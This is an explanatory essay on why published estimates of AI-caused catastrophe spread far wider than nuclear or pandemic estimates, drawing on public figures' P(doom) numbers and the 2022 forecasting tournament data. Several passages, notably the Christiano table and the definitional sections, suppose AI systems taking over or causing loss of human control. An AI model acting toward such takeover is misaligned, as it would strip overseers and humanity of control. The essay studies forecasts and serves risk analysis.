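# Why estimates of AI catastrophe vary far more than nuclear or pandemic estimates, and what this means for ranking AI first

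## The estimates and how their spread is measured

Researchers, executives and forecasters have published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe, ranging from below 0.01% to above 99.9%. Estimates for nuclear war and pandemics vary much less. The wide range for AI matters when ranking these risks, because AI comes first on some estimates and far from first on others.

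There are several competing explanations for why estimates of AI catastrophe vary so much. Forecasters may be answering different questions, about different outcomes over different periods. Or the cause may be that AI catastrophe, unlike nuclear war and pandemics, has no history from which to start a forecast. Some researchers think that experts form two camps with opposed views of how AI will develop. Others hold that the evidence doesn't justify any single probability, so forecasters have no reason to converge on one.

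### Terms

*P(doom)* is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to existential catastrophe. The term began as slang on the website LessWrong around 2009 and appeared in newspapers in 2023. People often give a P(doom) without stating an outcome, a date or a condition.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, defined two outcomes for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (the 2022 tournament). A *catastrophe* means the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and *extinction* means a fall in the human population to below 5,000. An *existential catastrophe* includes extinction but also covers a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, for instance under a world dictatorship that nobody can ever remove.

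Other writers define catastrophe differently. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if the harm would affect about 10% or more of the world's population, whether or not it killed them, and humanity could recover. One of their historical examples is the 1918 influenza, which killed 50–100 million people. That was roughly 3–6% of the world's population of about 1.8 billion, so it would not count as a catastrophe in the 2022 tournament.

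A *superforecaster* is a generalist forecaster with an excellent record on short-run questions in earlier tournaments. A *base rate* is how often events of a given kind have happened, which forecasters use as a starting point. For example, if a river has flooded twice in two centuries, the base rate is 1% a year.

### The public figures

Some of the best-known numbers go back to a plain statement by the person concerned. Others do not.

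The lowest estimate is attributed to Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of his own company, AMI Labs. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put him below 0.01% in 2024, "or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out", but quoted no statement of his. The remarks that journalists do quote are comparisons. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he calls any guess a wild one and doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which can't be converted to a number without knowing his probability of nuclear war. The title of a Fortune article by Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, makes his position on 1 October 2026 plain. The figure of 0.01% is therefore best read as someone's attempt to put a number on his firm rejection of the risk.

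Lists of estimates give 1–10% for William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher who writes about humanity's long-term future. That range comes from an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, lists him at 10–20%.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has also given more than one estimate. He usually puts the existential threat from AI at 10–20%, but in 2024, speaking only for himself, he put it at "more than 50 percent", according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, If Anyone Builds It's companion page to a book on AI and extinction. He reached the lower range by allowing for the views of colleagues who disagree with him. He told CNN, as Axios reports, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

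Geoffrey Irving's 50% estimate has a much clearer source, an essay under his own name. Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) wrote on 3 October 2026 that there is about a 50% chance "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He does not claim that the figure is precise. According to Главред's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, it is the midpoint of the 10–90% range he used to give.

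The estimate of Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is usually given as above 95%. AI Impacts, a research project that records estimates with their outcome and year, lists it as about 1, or certainty, based on a 2022 essay on artificial general intelligence "killing literally everyone". His later book with Nate Soares gives no percentage. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises the book as saying that everyone dies if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville, has the highest estimate. News reports have given it as 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.999999%, and he posted the last figure himself on X in March 2024.

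### The dispute of September 2026

Another estimate, "more than 10%", brought the subject to many people who were new to it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused both Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his post drew over 110 million views on X. The next day he was backed by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems keep to human intentions. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger's post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

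In a second post, Hubinger narrowed the claim, saying that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) reproduces both posts in English. The number was his own, and Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Anthropic had assigned no official probability to extinction.

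This statement is precise for a P(doom) estimate because it specifies an outcome (the death of all humans) and a deadline (ten years). The probability is still loose, since "more than 10%" fits someone who puts the chance at 11% as well as someone who puts it at 80%.

Many people thought the post was a communications blunder. Others suspected fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The marketing theory would have to explain why influential figures in AI, including Hinton, had voiced similar odds for years, as Axios notes. International Business Times Australia reports that Hinton told BBC Newsnight that same week that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said nobody knows how to estimate it.

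Software engineers raised a different complaint. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that journalists and other non-technical people hear "10%" from a head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, whereas a passenger who heard such odds from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane. Hinton's two remarks on Newsnight fit that description well.

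### Three ways to measure spread

How far apart are two estimates? Take 0.01% and 90%.

The simplest way to measure the spread is to subtract one estimate from the other, which gives a gap of about 90 percentage points. Percentage points are the right unit for expected harm, because each point represents the same number of expected deaths wherever it lies on the scale. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons this way in his October 2026 blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This holds whether the probability starts at 50% or at 1%.

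Dividing 90% by 0.01% gives a ratio of 9,000, or almost four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Ratios bring out disagreement about small probabilities. Estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are only about one percentage point apart, but the first is 100 times the second, and an insurer would charge very different premiums for them.

The last method uses odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 0.01% becomes odds of 1 to 9,999 and 90% becomes odds of 9 to 1. The second is about 90,000 times the first. Taking the logarithm gives the *log-odds*:

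log-odds = log₁₀( p / (1 − p) )

On this scale 0.01% lies at −4.00 and 90% at +0.95, a distance of 4.95, and each whole step multiplies the odds by ten. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. Moving a person from 0.01% to 90% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 90,000, or roughly five independent findings with a likelihood ratio of ten each.

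The public figures look like this after conversion:

| Person | Public figure | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | below 0.01% | below 1 to 9,999 | below −4.00 |
| MacAskill | 1–10% | 1 to 99, up to 1 to 9 | −2.00 to −0.95 |
| Hinton | 10–20% | 1 to 9, up to 1 to 4 | −0.95 to −0.60 |
| Hubinger | above 10% | above 1 to 9 | above −0.95 |
| Irving | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky | above 95% | above 19 to 1 | above +1.28 |
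| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 999 to 1 | +3.00 |
| Yampolskiy | 99.999999% | about 100 million to 1 | +8.00 |

The last two rows differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but their odds differ by a factor of about 100,000, which is more than the factor between the odds for 0.01% and 90%. Log-odds are very sensitive to how many nines someone writes in an estimate close to 100%. Ratios are similarly sensitive near zero, and the lowest figure on the public list is one that LeCun may never have given. If 0.1% represented his view better, the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates would fall from 9,000 to 900, while the gap in percentage points would hardly change.

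The choice of scale can even change which risk looks the most disputed. Here are three invented risks, each with a low and a high estimate:

| | Low estimate | High estimate | Gap in points | Ratio | Factor in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.01% | 1% | 0.99 | 100 | 101 |
| Risk B | 10% | 70% | 60 | 7 | 21 |
| Risk C | 50% | 99.9% | 49.9 | 2 | 999 |

Risk B is the most disputed in percentage points, Risk A in ratios and Risk C in odds. Each result is correct for its measure. When everyone thinks a risk is small, the estimates can't be many points apart. If they are all below 2%, they differ by less than two points, however strongly people disagree. Comparing risks in points therefore tends to make AI look more disputed than a risk with uniformly low estimates, merely because some people's AI estimates are high.

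The ratio between two estimates depends on whether they are stated as chances of disaster or of survival. The estimates for Risk C become 50% and 0.1% when restated as chances of survival, so their ratio rises from 2 to 500, while the ratio for Risk A falls from 100 to almost exactly 1. Distances in log-odds stay the same, because the restatement only changes the sign of each value. Ratios and odds give nearly identical results for probabilities of a few per cent or less, such as those for Risk A, so the choice between them matters only when some estimates are high.

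A group's estimates are usually summarized by the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th, and *spread* will mostly mean that ratio. The 95th percentile is the value that 95% of the group's estimates do not exceed. Excluding the highest and lowest 5% of estimates helps because a single answer of exactly 0%, such as the one recorded for the investor Marc Andreessen, would make the ratio of highest to lowest infinite.

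### Why a list of famous people is not a sample

A percentile means little unless the group was chosen by a rule, and the public lists follow no such rule. Journalists go to people with striking views and quote their most striking answers. Compilers have their own leanings. PauseAI, which publishes the *List of p(doom) values*, campaigns to halt AI development and ends the list with an appeal to join. The forum post that gives a range of 10% to 99% draws on podcasts about AI safety. Its compiler, bardoonii, conceded to a critic that these podcasts favour guests who already take the problem seriously, and asked readers for episodes with guests whose estimates are below 5%. Some people on the lists also have money at stake, and Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* flags a conflict of interest for those who lead or co-founded frontier AI companies.

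The lists also leave out people who decline to give a number. Gowers describes himself as "far too uncertain" to argue for any position, and he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he does not know how worried to be. Nobody knows how many researchers would give the same answer.

It is hard to say whether this selection raises or lowers the average estimate. Safety podcasts miss people who dismiss the risk, but newspapers seek out LeCun because he dismisses it, and people with moderate or unformed views are the most likely to be left out. The lists do show that informed people hold estimates that differ by factors of thousands. To learn how common each view is, and whether opinion on nuclear war or pandemics is just as scattered, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions about every risk, as the Forecasting Research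 Institute did with the 169 participants in its 2022 tournament.

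## How much wider the AI spread is

Across all participants in the 2022 tournament, forecasts of human extinction by 2100 varied about 85 times as widely for AI as for nuclear war. The tournament's few nuclear specialists, however, disagreed slightly more about nuclear war than about AI. Disagreement about pandemics is hard to compare because most of the available figures are group medians, which don't show how much individuals differ.

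### How the tournament worked

According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute found the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* swaps the two numbers, but there must have been more than 80 superforecasters, because 88 answered the question on AI extinction. Some experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, while others studied existential risk in general.

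In the first of the tournament's four stages, participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they discussed the questions in teams, and each team produced a joint forecast. Each team also wrote a wiki page with the best argument for its median, the case for higher and lower numbers, and any remaining disagreements. Participants could revise their own forecasts until 31 October 2022. The results come from this last stage, after months of discussion in which few participants changed their minds.

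Rewarding accurate forecasts of extinction is difficult, because nobody would be alive to be paid if extinction happened. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Institute therefore gave most of its prize money for arguments that persuaded other participants, correct forecasts of smaller events that might come first, such as a limited nuclear exchange, and correct guesses of what other participants would answer. The extinction forecasts themselves are honest opinions from people who had no direct financial stake in them.

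All this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Afterwards, the estimate for an AI catastrophe on the forecasting site Metaculus rose from 6% to 15% in about a year. But when the Institute asked a few tournament participants in May 2023 whether they wanted to change their answers, most did not. Even a general rise in the estimates would not necessarily change the spread, because multiplying every forecast by the same number leaves the ratios between them the same.

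The choice of participants is a more serious problem. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes existential risk unusually seriously. The experts also dropped out more often than the superforecasters (51% versus 19%). Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of the tournament.

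The spread of the pooled forecasts depends on the mix of participants. If one group includes people who chose to work on existential risk and the other consists of generalists, their combined forecasts can vary more than those of either group alone.

### Extinction forecasts to 2100

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, calculated the spread from the individual forecasts. He first turned each person's probability of extinction between 2023 and 2100, R, into a constant annual risk, a, over those 78 years:

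a = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/78)

Annual risks of this size are hard to picture, so the table shows Grilo's ratios alongside the total risks by 2100 that the annual figures imply. For example, the 95th percentile for AI is an annual risk of 0.593%, which gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − 0.00593)^78, or 37%. "Natural causes" covers disasters such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, but not disease. The percentiles and ratios exclude answers of exactly zero.

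| Extinction by 2100 | AI | Nuclear war | Natural causes | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 163 | 161 | 159 | 157 |
| Answers of exactly zero | 7 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 5th percentile | 0.9 in a million | 7 in a million | 0.15 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.005% | 2.2% |
| 95th percentile | 37% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 49% |
| Highest answer | 92% | 50% | 50% | 96% |
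| 95th to 5th percentile, annual risk | 489,000 | 5,760 | 66,500 | 67,600 |
| 95th to 5th percentile, total risk | 393,000 | 5,650 | 66,200 | 49,400 |

The two ratios for AI differ because humanity can go extinct only once. Adding up 78 annual risks of 0.593% would give 46%, but each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then, so the total is 37%. This correction makes little difference for small risks. The spread for AI is 85 times that for nuclear war when measured by annual risk, and 70 times when measured by total risk over all 78 years.

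The choice of scale can change which risk has the widest spread, but AI's is also the widest on the other two measures. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of total risk is 37 percentage points for AI, four for nuclear war and one for natural causes. The odds at the 95th percentile are about 625,000 times those at the 5th for AI, 5,900 times for nuclear war and 67,000 times for natural causes.

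Natural causes have the second-widest spread by ratio, more than ten times that for nuclear war. The spread for AI is only six or seven times that for natural causes. The contrast between AI and nuclear war is therefore partly due to unusually close agreement about nuclear war. Grilo misses this in his discussion, where he gives the range of ratios as 66,500 to 489,000 and overlooks the 5,760 for nuclear war in his table.

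Measured in ratios, almost all of the extra spread in AI forecasts, compared with nuclear war forecasts, comes from people who think extinction from AI is unlikely but disagree about how unlikely. The spread above the median is similar for both risks: the 95th percentile is 37 times the median for AI and 40 times the median for nuclear war. Below the median, the spread is much wider for AI. The median is about 10,600 times the 5th percentile for AI, but only 143 times for nuclear war.

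In percentage points, though, the AI estimates spread more above the median than below it. The estimates below the median are all within one point of each other, and the other 36 points of the gap come from the upper half. Expected deaths depend on percentage points, so most of the dispute about expected deaths is in the upper half.

### The answers of zero

Grilo excluded the zeros because he thinks nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. He supposes the people who entered them meant an astronomically small number. Superforecasters gave six of the seven zeros for AI, eight of the ten for nuclear war and six of the nine for natural causes.

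Although few answers are zeros, leaving them out affects the comparison considerably. Zeros make up 4.3% of the answers on AI, just under the 5% needed to make the 5th percentile zero, compared with 6.2% of the answers on nuclear war and 5.7% of those on natural causes. If the zeros counted, nuclear war would have a wider spread than AI, because its 5th percentile would be zero and its ratio infinite, while the ratio for AI would be enormous but finite.

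That reversal is weak evidence about people's beliefs, because it depends on three or four participants who typed 0 where they might have typed 0.0000001. But it shows that a few forecasts can greatly change the ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile in this data. With the zeros removed, only about eight AI forecasts lie below the 5th percentile and about eight above the 95th, so "several hundred thousand" is a safer description of the ratio than 489,000.

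The interquartile range, which compares the answer a quarter of the way up the list with the one three-quarters of the way up, is more robust because a zero counts as just one low answer, whatever number the person had in mind. Among the superforecasters, the largest group, this range was still wider for AI than for nuclear war or natural causes on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of the logarithms of their answers was also largest for AI. It probably understates the disagreement, because zero has no logarithm and those answers have to be left out.

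Another reason to be careful with the lower end is that people may not express very small probabilities consistently. The smallest non-zero forecast for AI corresponds to a total risk of one in 100 billion, and the smallest for nuclear war to one in a trillion. An employee of the Institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, wrote that forecasting low probabilities "is very little studied". If one person writes one in a million and another writes one in a billion, they may have nearly the same opinion and different habits with decimal places, but the ratio between their forecasts would still be a thousandfold.

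### Differences between groups and dates

Much of the disagreement is within the groups. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one. The 29 AI experts' forecasts for 2100 look closer together. Two were far lower than the rest, which were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, a range of almost a thousandfold. The experts' standard deviation on a logarithmic scale was still roughly the same as the superforecasters', perhaps because two outliers weigh heavily in a group of 29. The 15 people who studied existential risk in general agreed most closely, with forecasts that varied by a factor of between ten and a hundred.

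The superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war clustered around 1 in 1,000. The AI experts, who had no special knowledge of nuclear war, disagreed more. The 14 nuclear experts' estimates for nuclear war spanned a few orders of magnitude, slightly more than their estimates for AI. With so few people, one or two unusual answers could produce that result. Still, these 14 are the only nuclear specialists in the comparison, and their estimates don't support the idea that nuclear experts agree about nuclear war while everyone disagrees about AI.

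Forecasts of extinction from AI also differed more, in ratio terms, for 2030 than for 2100. The AI experts' answers for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. The generalists on existential risk, who had nearly agreed about 2100, were widely scattered on 2030. The superforecasters' interquartile range was also wider for 2030, most clearly for AI and to a lesser extent for nuclear war.

This is surprising, since the near future should be easier to predict, but the scale partly explains it. Most participants thought extinction by 2030 very unlikely, so their forecasts could be far apart in ratio terms but close in percentage points. Forecasts for 2100 can differ by 90 percentage points. Consistent with this, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament's results, reports that the participants most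 convinced of AI risk were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones.

Some of the disagreement about AI extends to other risks. According to the Institute's announcement, participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. People seem to differ in how dangerous they think the world is, which widens the spread for every risk but can't explain why the spread is so much wider for AI.

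### Pandemics

The Institute left questions about extinction and catastrophe from pathogens out of the main tournament. Participants there had to discuss and write down their reasoning, and the organisers feared that a good argument for a high probability might also show someone how to build a weapon. They instead asked these questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without requesting reasons. All 89 superforecasters and 14 biological-risk experts completed the first survey, but only 73 superforecasters and seven experts completed the second.

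Williams reports medians from these surveys, so there is no equivalent of Grilo's ratio for pandemics. The experts' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 1%, 100 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. The specialists' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction from AI and about seven times for extinction from nuclear war. By this measure, the groups disagreed far more about engineered pathogens than about AI.

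Seven experts are a weak basis for such a claim, and they were not typical of their field, since the Institute recruited partly among people interested in existential risk. The answers were also unstable. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell by about a factor of ten, while the experts' rose slightly. Both groups lowered their medians for natural pathogens by about a factor of ten. Some of this may reflect who dropped out, but the medians changed too much within months, on a question the participants weren't debating, to be treated as firm.

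The gap between experts and superforecasters depends strongly on how severe the outcome is. In the main tournament, the experts' median probability of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years was 2.6 times the superforecasters'. For a natural pathogen, it was 2.2 times. For pathogens killing more than 10% of humanity, covered in the separate surveys, the ratio was just under four for engineered pathogens, and the two groups practically agreed on natural ones. The ratio for engineered pathogens reached 100 only for extinction.

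The two groups also gave similar estimates for smaller events. The median expert expected 0.5 pathogen escapes from laboratories by 2050 that would each kill more than 1,000 people, and the median superforecaster expected 0.68. For biological weapons attacks on that scale, the medians were 3.4 and 2. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes to disaster. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of routes the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose.

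The pattern is similar for nuclear war, where the specialists' median was twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe by 2100 and about seven times for extinction. Grilo's ratios all concern extinction, so they may exaggerate how much people disagree about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. His analysis doesn't address whether AI's lead over nuclear war would shrink at that level.

For pandemics as severe as some in history, the tournament's teams started from similar estimates. They usually put the historical rate of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.1% to 0.5% a year. Over 78 years, that gives a probability of 7.5% to 32%, slightly more than a fourfold range. Most teams used 0.3–0.35% a year, which implies 21–24% by 2100, and then adjusted downwards for modern medicine.

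Published estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe from biological risks vary more. Williams lists six, including two from the tournament. The highest is 3.3%, which the philosopher Toby Ord gave for an existential catastrophe by 2120 in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. The lowest is 0.01%, which a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong gave for what it called "infinite impact" by 2115. The highest is 330 times the lowest, but the outcomes and dates differ, and several of the six numbers summarise the views of a whole group, which removes the most extreme individuals. Individual estimates could still differ by a factor of many thousands, so we can't conclude from these figures that people disagree less about pandemics than about AI.

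### Nuclear polls outside the tournament

Researchers have asked nuclear experts for probabilities since the 1980s. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey, of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, and collects the earlier ones. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, questioned experts on nuclear proliferation in 1988 and 1997. In 2005, US senator Richard Lugar polled 79 specialists in proliferation and national security. In 2015, the Project for the Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, polled 50 national security experts.

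| Survey | Respondents | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| Lugar, 2005 | 79 specialists | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015 | 50 security experts | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 6.8% | 0.45% |
| 2022 tournament | 12 nuclear experts | At least 10% of humanity dead by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
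| 2022 tournament | 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.063% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | At least 10 million dead before 2045 | 5% | about 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | about 0.05% |

The annual figures in the first five rows come from Williams and colleagues, and the last two come from the same kind of calculation. Their paper gives the median for the PS21 poll as 5% in the text but 6.8% in its table.

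The annual risk in the Lugar survey is more than 40 times the superforecasters' figure in the last row. Most of that difference comes from what the surveys asked, not from disagreement. The 2005 survey would have counted a terrorist attack with a single bomb, while the later surveys asked about wars that kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. Medians also don't show whether the 79 respondents in the Lugar survey all answered close to 20% or were scattered between 0% and 100%. The old polls therefore neither confirm nor refute the narrow nuclear spread that Grilo found.

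Two forecasts give some reason to doubt that nuclear estimates are solid. In 2024, superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear disaster killing at least 10 million people before 2045 at 1%. Two years earlier, a different group of superforecasters had put the chance of one killing at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050 at 1.8%. Any disaster that met the second threshold would also meet the first, yet the second received the higher probability despite being 80 times as high. The five extra years can't account for this, because the annual probability is higher too. The forecasts came from different people at different times, but such an inconsistency would be surprising if forecasters shared a well-founded view of nuclear risk.

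In the 2024 survey, the median estimate was 1% among superforecasters, 5% among experts and 10% among a sample of the American public. Williams and colleagues plotted the individual forecasts on a logarithmic axis to show the variation between 0% and 10%, which suggests that many answers lay in that range.

### A newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about catastrophes caused by AI and catastrophes from any cause, using the tournament's definition. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives medians for both questions, but no percentiles and no separate figures for nuclear war or pandemics. The results update the level of the estimates but don't show whether the spread has narrowed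 since 2022.

The Institute also calculated the share of total risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median expert's share was about two-thirds if AI advances rapidly and about 30% if it advances slowly. Those who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so it is hard to imagine one without it. Others considered the remaining dangers substantial in their own right. This overlap between AI and other risks makes it harder to compare AI with pandemics. A plague that somebody designed with an AI model could count as either, so respondents who classify it differently will give different numbers even if they expect the same events.

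## The view that people are answering different questions

Two people can give very different values for P(doom) and still expect the same future, because the term doesn't specify which event they are estimating. If most of the disagreement about AI were of this kind, the estimates would converge once everyone answered the same precise question.

King (2024) complains in the LessWrong essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people use "p(doom)" to mean different things. Some mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5–10 years, and others within 80–200 years. Others mean the chance that everyone dies soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, if it does, or soon after superintelligence arrives, if it does. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. King thinks there are about ten more meanings. People who argue about a short deadline may disagree about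 whether large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, can become AGI at all. People who argue about what follows superintelligence may disagree about how hard it is to align.

A comment under the essay gives an example. Alice says her P(doom) is 90%, meaning that humanity will probably lose control of its future to AI, though she doesn't particularly expect AI to kill everyone. Bob expects much the same but takes "doom" to mean death, so he answers 5%. Alice concludes that Bob thinks loss of control is only 5% likely. Her probability is 18 times his, or 171 times in odds, although they hardly differ about what will happen. They may also miss a real disagreement, which is that Bob is willing to build AI even if humanity loses control.

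### What a bare number leaves open

The outcome is the most obvious gap. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who later joined the US AI Safety Institute, published separate probabilities for several outcomes in April 2023:

| Event | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
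| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He defined "powerful" AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for other disasters that kill most people, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as creating a dystopia. In half of his takeover scenarios, most people survive.

Other writers have reduced Christiano's figures to different single numbers. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* takes its headline figure from a podcast on which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. Grey and Segerie list him at 46%, and others round that to 50%. A reader who found 20% in one place and 50% in another might think he had changed his mind.

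More recently, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That sounds most like the takeover in his table, but the remark includes no probability or date, so we can't tell how far he has moved from 22%.

Several well-known estimates are for loosely defined outcomes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two of them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, gave a 20% chance of AI turning out "catastrophic". Either phrase could cover events that most people survive.

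Some researchers set a far lower threshold for a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 AI experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of catastrophic outcomes. The experts judged that, without new safeguards, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years. The 2022 tournament's definition of a catastrophe required about 800 times as many deaths as the million in this study.

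Even the phrase "existential catastrophe" covers futures that have little in common. A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* notes that two people could give the same P(doom) when one expects AI to kill everyone for raw materials and the other expects a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and people live well. Preventing these two outcomes may take quite different measures. Naming the specific event removes the ambiguity and still allows a numerical estimate. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* dislikes the term "P(doom)" because it is ambiguous, but thinks that anyone working to prevent an AI takeover should have a rough estimate of how likely one is.

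Deadlines matter just as much, and they are easy to drop or misstate. Hubinger gave more than 10% for human extinction "within the next decade". *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports this correctly in its text, but the summary at the top changes the deadline to "this decade". Hubinger's deadline is September 2036, while "this decade" ends in 2030 at the latest. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030 and about 54% by the end of 2100. Hubinger didn't say the risk is constant, and he may well expect most of it to come early, but the calculation shows how much an estimate can depend on its deadline. A reply to King on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who think that current language models won't lead to AGI but that real AGI would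 be hard to align. They could give a low estimate for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

Many estimates also depend on a condition that people leave out when they repeat them. Irving's 50% is his probability of extinction if somebody creates superintelligence. Two people could accept that figure but disagree about how likely superintelligence is to arrive this century. If one puts the chance at 40%, their probability of extinction by this route is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If the other puts it at 2%, theirs is 1%.

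Estimates can also be conditional on what people do about the danger. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, allowing for the efforts people will make to stop it, and about 50% if nobody made any effort. He added that it is hard to say what "no effort" would mean, since companies have commercial reasons to keep their products under control.

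It isn't always clear which disasters count as caused by AI. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, puts the chance of doom at 5–50%, depending on the definition, and includes every scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. Christiano, by contrast, wouldn't describe deaths as "from AI" if AI sped up technological change and a new weapon then killed most people, although he includes those deaths in his 46%. One of King's commenters suggests that most people who work on AI risk attribute nearly all other dangers to AI, because they expect it either to solve those dangers or to make them worse.

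Finally, a number may be a person's own judgement or a compromise with other people's. Hinton's two estimates, 10–20% and above 50%, differ for this reason. Lists rarely include this distinction. If some people on a list defer to their colleagues and others don't, their numbers can differ even if they find the same arguments equally convincing.

### The AI Impacts surveys

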